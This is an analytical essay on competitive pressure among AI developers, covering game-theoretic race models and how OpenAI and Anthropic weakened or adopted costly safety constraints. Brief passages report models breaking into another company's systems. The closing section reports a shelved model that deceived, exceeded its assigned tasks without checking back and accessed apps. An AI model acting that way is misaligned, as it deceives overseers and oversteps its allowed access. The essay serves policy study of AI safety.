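| Developers | Hurdle, per month | Compute for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

With more developers, each causes a smaller part of the industry's hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. These figures assume that the number of developers does not change how dangerous the industry as a whole is at a given research share. If each new developer instead added its own full hazard, the contest's part of the hurdle would peak at three developers and then decline. Individual developers might slow down as more joined, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

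Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed instead of safety, and if one of them reaches AGI, a catastrophe is more likely than it would be with fewer firms.

Polborn (2025) had earlier found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and the loosest restriction determines the risk for everyone. A lone player would take no avoidable risk, because it would win the prize anyway. A race between two players is the most reckless, and adding more players makes it safer.

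In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth of what each player would lose in a catastrophe, and a small advantage in strength nearly decides the contest. The formula then gives a catastrophe probability of about 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. If strength matters a tenth as much, the probability is about 7% with two players and under 5% with five. These figures are for the safest outcomes the players can sustain. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to abandon all restrictions, because a player that adopted restrictions alone would weaken its position in the contest without making anyone safer.

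The disagreement comes from how the models treat a player's own loss. Polborn's player dies in a catastrophe however many others die with it, so extra rivals do not reduce the harm it expects from loosening its restrictions, but they do make a small loosening less likely to win the contest. In Gan's main version, extra developers reduce each one's contribution to the danger and increase the business it can take. In all three models, competition is more dangerous than a single developer, but they disagree on whether a fourth or fifth developer adds to the pressure.

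### Racing towards a loss

The developers in Gan's model can lose only the value of their businesses, so their expected payoffs never fall below zero. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by contrast, firms race above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

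Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works through the payoffs for two rivals deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Suppose the system is worth $150 billion to whoever deploys it, deployment costs $90 billion, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each rival $1 trillion. The one that deploys gets the $150 billion only if the system is safe, and has an expected payoff of

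0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 90 = −$55 billion.

The other gets nothing from the system but shares the catastrophe, so it expects to lose $100 billion. Each would rather go first, at an expected loss of $55 billion, than let its rival do so. If the catastrophe cost $10 trillion instead, the first to deploy would expect to lose $955 billion and the other $1,000 billion. Going first would still be better by $45 billion, because each bears the same expected cost of the catastrophe whoever deploys. Tan calls the range of values in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and a larger catastrophe makes it wider.

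A developer that trusts itself more than its rival has an even stronger reason to go first. If it thought its own system had a 10% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe and its rival's had a 20% chance, going first would be better by $145 billion. With a $10 trillion catastrophe, the difference would be more than $1 trillion. Tan points out that the people most worried about the danger may therefore race the hardest.

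In their paper with Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI closer. If AGI arrives, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely in markets above the critical size, but less likely in smaller markets, where firms use enough of them for safety. In a small market, a limit on every developer's compute could therefore slow development but increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

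The cancellation in Tan's model requires the rival to deploy if the developer doesn't. In the example, if both waited, neither would pay for deployment or face the catastrophe, so each would have a payoff of zero instead of −$55 billion. A developer that expected its rival to wait would have no reason to deploy first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore studies what happens when developers can see whether a rival has stopped.

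## Whether rivals must follow

The fifth premise is that once one developer drops a constraint, its rivals do better by dropping theirs. Whether this is true depends on what they gain by following and how much a second careless developer adds to the risk from the first.

In the earlier invented example, dropping a constraint gained a developer 20, and a lead was worth another 10. Suppose there are two developers, and the one with the lead takes that 10 from the other's business. A developer that drops the constraint alone gains 30 before counting the risk. If both drop it, neither gets a lead and each gains 20. Each developer also expects to lose something from a possible disaster, whichever of them causes it.

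### Three games

Suppose first that each developer expects to lose 20 if one of them drops the constraint and 40 if both do. The table shows results relative to the outcome in which both keep the constraint. Each cell lists the developer's own result first, then its rival's.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| Developer drops | 10, −30 | −20, −20 |

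If the rival keeps the constraint, the developer gets 10 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the developer gets −20 by dropping it too and −30 by keeping it. Dropping is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and get −20 each, when keeping it would have given them 0 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at the RAND research institute in 1950.

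Now suppose the first developer to drop the constraint creates most of the danger, so that each developer expects to lose 40 if one drops it and 50 if both do.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps | 0, 0 | −50, −10 |
| Developer drops | −10, −50 | −30, −30 |

A developer whose rival keeps the constraint now loses 10 by dropping it. If both keep it, the outcome is therefore stable, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. The outcome is also stable if both drop it, because a developer that kept the constraint alone would get −50 instead of −30. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

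In the third game, most of the danger arises when the second developer also drops the constraint. Each developer expects to lose 10 if only one drops it and 60 if both do.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps | 0, 0 | −20, 20 |
| Developer drops | 20, −20 | −40, −40 |

Here the developer should drop the constraint if its rival keeps it, and keep it if its rival drops it. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The first developer to drop the constraint comes out ahead, and its rival does best not to follow.

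In all three games, the developer weighs a gain of 30 against the risk it would add by being the first careless developer or by following as the second.

| Game | Risk added by the first to drop | Risk added by the second | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 20 | Both drop |
| Stag hunt | 40 | 10 | Both keep, or both drop |
| Chicken | 10 | 50 | One drops, the other keeps |
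| No conflict | 40 | 40 | Both keep |

Developers will inevitably drop the constraint only if their competition is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a developer would drop it if its rival did, but neither has a reason to go first as long as each trusts the other to keep it. In chicken, the fifth premise is false, because a developer does better to keep the constraint when its rival drops it.

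### What decides the game

How much a developer gains by skipping a constraint depends on how much compute it takes up and how valuable a lead is. The gain is close to zero for a filter with a 1% overhead, so using the filter is in the developer's own interest if it prevents any serious harm to them. The gain can be large for a limit that takes half of a developer's compute, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

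Which game the developers are in also depends on how their risks combine. If each careless developer independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, one makes the total chance 10% and two make it 19%. The second adds almost as much risk as the first, so the game is a stag hunt only if the gain from carelessness is between 9% and 10% of what a developer would lose in the disaster. With a larger gain it is a prisoner's dilemma, and with a smaller one neither developer benefits from being careless.

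Developers face a stag hunt in a wider range of cases only if one careless developer can create almost all of the danger alone. For example, if an unmonitored model publishes a method for making a weapon, a second model that publishes the same method adds little danger. Developers face a game of chicken only if the danger grows faster than the number of careless developers, perhaps because a careful developer's systems help defend everyone against a careless one's.

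*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and brinkmanship with chicken. Dropping a compute constraint could fit any of these games, so naming the game does not replace working out the payoffs.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Being first to AGI is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. The advantage of accelerating, before the cost, is

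(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*).

With *A* at 100, *B* at 40 and *x* at 30%, this comes to 12. If *c* is less than 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 12, there are two stable outcomes: both countries stay at the baseline, or both accelerate. A country whose rival has accelerated always gains 12 by following, because it bears *c* either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country increased the risk. In this example, a country would no longer gain by following if its acceleration added more than 12 to *c*.

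The developers may also differ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest where small differences in ability matter a great deal.

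| Cost of catastrophe | Two equal states | One state has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses, the other races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the second row, the leading state pauses even though it knows the other will race, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and racing would mostly add danger. The trailing state has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. Companies have different interests from states, but the same reasoning suggests that a company with a clear lead has less reason than an evenly matched one to drop a constraint after a rival does.

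### Five factors that help developers cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Trust is a developer's confidence that the other will cooperate. The other four correspond to the four cells of a payoff table. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps the constraint, a developer should keep its own when

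*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Here *a* is a developer's payoff if both developers keep the constraint, *b* if only it keeps the constraint, *c* if only it drops the constraint, and *d* if both drop it. In the stag hunt above, these are 0, −50, −10 and −30, so keeping the constraint has the higher expected payoff only if the developer is more than 67% confident that its rival will keep it too. Raising *a* or *b* by 10, or lowering *c* or *d* by 10, reduces the required confidence to 50%.

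Constraints that operate inside a company are hard for outsiders to trust. Customers may notice if a developer removes a filter from its chatbot, but they can't see whether it still monitors its training runs or has moved chips away from safety research. A rival may not know either until the developer releases its next model earlier than expected.

Shared upside (*a*) is what both companies gain when both keep the constraint. Monitors that prevent break-ins like those of July 2026 might spare the whole industry new rules, and readable reasoning might help each company find faults in its own models.

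Low exposure (*b*) means a developer loses little if it keeps the constraint when its rivals don't. Exposure is low when the constraint adds little overhead and high when it delays a major training run. It is also lower when the developer's customers find it hard to leave.

A low advantage (*c*) means a developer gains little by dropping the constraint alone. Fines, lawsuits and leads that last only weeks all reduce the advantage. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is harder between close competitors, because each has more to gain from a small improvement in speed.

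Shared downside (*d*) is the harm to both developers when both drop the constraint. It influences a developer's choice only if that developer believes in it. A developer that underestimates the risk will see less reason to cooperate, and more cautious developers will anticipate this and trust it less.

In a game of chicken, trust has the opposite effect, an exception that Askell and colleagues mention in their notes. With the payoffs above, a developer should keep the constraint only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to keep it. A public promise to keep monitoring would therefore give the rival a reason to stop monitoring.

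Repeated choices make cooperation easier. Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma above over many rounds, and each drops the constraint for good once the other does. A developer that defects gets 10 in the first round and −20 in every later one. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, cooperating is better when 20 × *d* / (1 − *d*) exceeds 10, so *d* must be more than one third. A developer that expects the next few months to decide the contest may have a *d* below one third.

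Abraham and colleagues add that cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Each has reason to defect in that round, so the threat of retaliation fails in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In their model of repeated investment, AGI may instead arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development yields high returns in the meantime.

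Askell and colleagues acknowledge that modeling the decision as a choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple. A company can monitor half as much of its work, or use a cheaper monitor that misses more. Its rivals might disagree on whether that counts as dropping the constraint, which makes retaliation harder to justify and mistakes more likely.

### A safety threshold that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, models two developers who can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Each developer's capability grows with its speed. Safety improves at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, that neither developer controls, and this sets a moving threshold.

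There is no danger while both developers are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits. Two developers on the threshold can stay there by developing at speed *g*, which is called pacing.

A developer's profit grows at a rate *α* when it races and falls at a rate *β* when its rival races. Suppose *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.10 a year and *β* is 0.06 a year. If both race, their profits grow by 4% a year. If both pace, growth is half as fast, at 2%. Racing therefore adds 2 percentage points of growth, and both developers prefer it if the yearly hazard is below

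(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

A developer that slows to half speed while its rival races gives up half of its own growth, or 5 percentage points, and gets nothing in return from the rival. Even so, a developer that is ahead can gain by staying on the threshold for a while, because its rival creates no danger until it has caught up. This is worthwhile if the hazard exceeds

(1 − *g*) × *α* = 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

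The two cutoffs give three ranges. The next table shows the value of each developer's future profits as a multiple of its current yearly profit, assuming a 10% discount rate and a hazard that doesn't depend on how far the developers are above the threshold. If the hazard rises with that distance, the model uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

| Hazard while racing, per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is stable |
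|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Only pacing |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both developers prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up, and the threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

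None of these ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. When only racing is stable, the developers are better off racing, at least in profits, and when both are better off pacing, they can sustain it. Neither is tempted to defect, because each sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond before the other builds a lead. The public may still be much worse off in the lowest range, since developers that count only their own profits would accept a hazard of almost 2% a year for slightly faster growth.

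Pacing also depends on how far ahead of safety the developers already are. With a hazard of 3%, two equal developers above the threshold would both pause if safety could catch up within about 2.6 years, and race if it would take longer. With a hazard of 6%, the limit rises to about 6.9 years.

Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.008 and 0.02, and a hazard of 3% would make pacing the only stable outcome. This differs from Gan's model, in which racing developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, better safety research reduces the gain from exceeding the safe speed.

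### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers often use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore includes a version in which a model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag *L*. If one developer starts racing while the other continues at speed *g*, it builds a lead of

*L* × (1 − *g*)

before the other notices. With a lag of six months and *g* at 0.5, the lead is equal to three months of full-speed development. The rival may then race too, but both now move at the same speed, so it never catches up.

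The prisoner's dilemma returns if the lag is long enough. With the same growth and discount rates as before, the longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the hazard.

| Hazard while racing, per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

These lags seem generous because profits in the example change slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, including the hazard and the discount rate, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.5, and the 4.8-year limit would shrink to just under six months. Those rates may better fit an industry whose two largest developers increased their combined revenue nearly fivefold in ten months. Outside evaluators who reported on internal models could shorten the lag.

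Fudenberg and Koh had already studied a related problem in *Racing to Ruin*, where a developer that stops can't start again and its rival learns of this only after a delay. A developer might keep going, hoping its rival will stop first and leave it with a lead. If it would learn of the stop quickly, the lead is too small to justify the extra danger. Quick detection therefore makes it harder to gain from a rival's restraint, as well as from racing in secret.

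### Earlier models of the race

Economists and AI researchers didn't always think that information made races safer. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team decides only how much safety to sacrifice for speed. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leading team takes just enough risk to be sure of winning, which can be a great deal of risk when a rival is close behind.

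*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post about a similar model, attributes such races to a sharp jump in the payoffs. If the team that spends more on capability always wins, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. If luck also matters, the same cut improves the odds only slightly, and the team may decide it isn't worth the risk. A commenter on the post thought real races had few such jumps, because nobody knows who will win and the runner-up can still earn a lot. Timing also matters, since Armstrong's teams choose once and can't punish a rival that cuts safety, whereas the developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to what they learn.

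In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modeled how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. Abraham and colleagues cite their model among the work showing that changes in what competitors know can promote cooperation.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and co-authors, models the race as many rounds. In each round, teams choose SAFE or UNSAFE and divide a market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team that is found out earns nothing from that round. If the market is worth 4, safety costs 1 and an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast, a team that goes unsafe alone earns 2.4 per round if undetected, compared with 1 if both teams are safe. The advantage in that round disappears once the chance of discovery exceeds about 58%. These figures leave out the prize at the end of the race, which gives the team another reason to hurry.

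*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) builds on this model but considers only teams that are always safe or always unsafe. These teams can't follow a rival or respond to its restraint, so testing the fifth premise requires evidence from players who can adapt to what their rivals do.

### Experiments with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked them to act as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

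A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The analysis covered 338 people.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later.

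The high share of Unsafe choices at 90% is less reckless than it looks. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win and carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who takes that one risk can expect to earn about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players choose Safe throughout.

The best evidence for the fifth premise is how players responded to each other. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. In the analysis planned before the experiment, which allowed for some pairs being more careless than others, the association was smaller and just missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

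The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The experiment also leaves out the externality. Only the winner can suffer a setback, so one player's carelessness never harms the other or the public. The experiment tests whether the desire to win leads people to copy an unsafe rival, and the results suggest that it does for many, but far from all. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game adopted more extreme policies than people did.

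*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about companies and states developing advanced AI. Cooperation was difficult, and races arose between companies, between states, and between state-backed companies. Poor safety at one country's leading companies could lead a rival state to attack. Such games can help identify possible responses, but they can't show how often real developers would choose them.

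### If a rival will run the risk anyway

A developer may argue that its restraint is pointless because a rival will create the danger regardless. This is true in Abraham and colleagues' model, where one accelerating country already causes the full harm, but not if a second careless developer adds to the risk. If two careless developers each create an independent 10% risk, the total is 19%. A developer that keeps its constraint reduces that to 10%, even if its rival never changes course.

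The argument is also weaker for a leader than for a developer that is far behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, so a state's pause reduces the danger only if that state might still win. The table uses the same contest as before, with the other state racing in every case.

| State deciding whether to pause | Chance of catastrophe if it races | Chance if it pauses |
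|---|---|---|
| The leader, with an 88% chance on equal terms | 15% | 5.7% |
| One of two equals | 15% | 12.3% |
| The state behind, with a 12% chance on equal terms | 15% | 14.6% |

The excuse is nearly true for the state that is behind, but badly wrong for the leader, since the leader's pause removes more than half of the danger. Restraint by one of Gan's three developers also helped, but less than a third as much as a common limit would have.

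Some of the benefit may disappear if customers, researchers and investors move from the careful developer to the careless one, which could then do more dangerous work. The size of this effect depends on why the careful developer loses business. If its chips are busy running monitors, customers may go elsewhere for capacity, and the rival will have to serve them with chips it could have used for research.

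A developer may be right that restraint would cost it money, but that doesn't mean restraint would achieve nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that keeps the constraint after its rival has dropped it is 10 worse off than if it had dropped the constraint too. But the rival is 30 better off, because it keeps its lead and faces less risk, and the public is safer.

In a stag hunt, the belief that a rival will be careless can also be self-fulfilling. With the payoffs above, if each of two developers thought the other had a 60% chance of keeping the constraint, both would drop it, even though each would prefer that both keep it.

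A more demanding version of the argument is that a careful developer should cut some safety to stop a reckless one from winning. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers a developer that steadily gains speed as it gives up its safety advantage, until it is as fast and reckless as its rival and has an even chance of winning. With a commenter's correction to the mathematics, a developer that cares only about a safe outcome, whoever produces it, should cut safety only if its chance of winning would otherwise be below 25%.

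Suppose a developer that keeps all its safety constraints has a 10% chance of beating its rival. Its system would have a 90% chance of being safe, and its rival's only 30%, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 36%. The best it can do is give up three eighths of its safety advantage, which raises its chance of winning to 25% and the chance of a safe outcome to about 39%. If it gives up the whole advantage, the chance of a safe outcome falls to 30%, lower than if it had kept every constraint.

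## What developers have done with costly constraints

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened safety commitments that could have required a great deal of compute or time. Both also adopted resource-intensive new constraints without waiting for their rivals. In two of the three cases of weakening, the company cited competition as a reason. There is no clear case of a developer dropping a constraint because a rival had dropped one first.

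### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's were far below the promised amount. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down this team's requests. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation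 put the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or very little at first and most at the end. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, the promised amount would soon have become a small share of the total.

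| Meaning of the pledge | Share of all compute in July 2023 | January 2024 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.3% |

On the less generous reading, OpenAI would have had to give the team about 1.6% of its compute by May 2024. That is within the range the New Yorker reported, so OpenAI could argue that it had kept its word. But the team needed more. Leike wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and one source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

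OpenAI never gave a reason for the shortfall. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure, though even a company without rivals would be tempted to use scarce chips for products. Office politics may also have contributed. Sutskever, the one member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about chips, had voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and five of Kahn's sources said the team then had more trouble getting compute. Another said the trouble had existed from the start.

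OpenAI may also have changed its research strategy. In their reply to Leike, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for much stronger ones.

Nothing suggests that a rival cut its own safety research in response. A rival would first have had to know about the shortfall, and Kahn's article on it appeared ten months after the pledge, when the team no longer existed.

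### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and which safeguards it needs. The version published in April 2025 requires safeguards at two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system at either level without protections comparable to its own, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area of capability.

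OpenAI set three conditions for the change. It must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI must protect its own system better than the rival does and offer evidence of this. OpenAI said the last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

OpenAI's announcement of the new framework shortened the clause to a single sentence ending "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on that sentence, which omits the three conditions.

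Because of the condition about overall risk, the clause applies only when a second careless developer adds little to the danger from the first. If each unmonitored model adds its own risk of escaping control, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards.

The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the rival adds little protection if the rival has none, because very weak safeguards would satisfy it. Protection then depends mostly on the condition on overall risk. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Elsewhere in the framework, the company's internal safety group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence OpenAI's decisions without the public notice that the clause requires.

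The clause is evidence that OpenAI took the fifth premise seriously enough to plan for it, but there is no public sign that the company has used the clause to lower a safeguard and match a rival.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

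Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has one set of measures that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic explained that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a race it thought likely rather than responding to a particular rival. In a stag hunt, expecting such a race is enough to end cooperation, even if every developer would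 rather keep its constraints.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the revision. The capability levels meant to trigger stricter protections had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer studies had not shown that the risk was high, and stronger models were available by the time such a study ended. Anthropic also said that the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and that some of the protections it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report that described its own strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

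Competition explains better than impossibility why Anthropic stopped promising to pause. A developer that cannot provide a protection has not dropped it to gain an advantage, but the old policy called for a developer in that position to pause, and Anthropic could still have done that. An Anthropic executive told TIME, Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that a Wall Street Journal article blaming competitive pressure "oversimplifies the situation" but was not wrong. He added that many outside observers believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments.

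Anthropic's revised policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
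| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a developer to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. The promise that applies to a developer in the lead fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a clear leader has the best reason to pause.

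Anthropic also made it harder to justify a risk by pointing to other companies. If that reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report containing it. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer can approve the report.

The revision did not turn off any existing safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, and a newer version of these added only about 1% to the compute used to run a model. It gave up its unconditional promise to pause, which could have stopped its progress altogether. The first premise predicts this pattern, since a developer under competitive pressure gains little by dropping a light constraint but a lot by dropping a burdensome one.

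OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic towards more safety in 2023, adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Anthropic. Rivals made no similar move towards less safety after February 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before continuing it. Anthropic had revised its own policy four more times by July, and the version then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

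### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI confirmed in an announcement that in 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, which delayed products as well as research. It wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into more secure environments first, and on 18 August a significant number of other tasks involving Astra were still on hold.

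In June, OpenAI staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Under its new rules, the company also expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false.

These measures count against the argument, because they were expensive and OpenAI adopted them without a promise that its rivals would do the same. OpenAI was also keeping an earlier commitment. Since 2025, its Preparedness Framework had required safeguards during development as well as at release for any model with Critical capability. OpenAI had no such model when it wrote that rule, but it applied the rule when Astra appeared to have reached that level.

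But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and TechSpot noted that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. The threat of regulation may have already changed OpenAI's incentives, since a developer that expects a law may prefer to choose its own restrictions first.

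The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. The company launched GPT-6 Astra that month, but it had given no date for resuming its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

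Anthropic did not visibly follow, and said it had no need to slow down. The claim that it paused some training after its own incidents comes from an AI-generated summary.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

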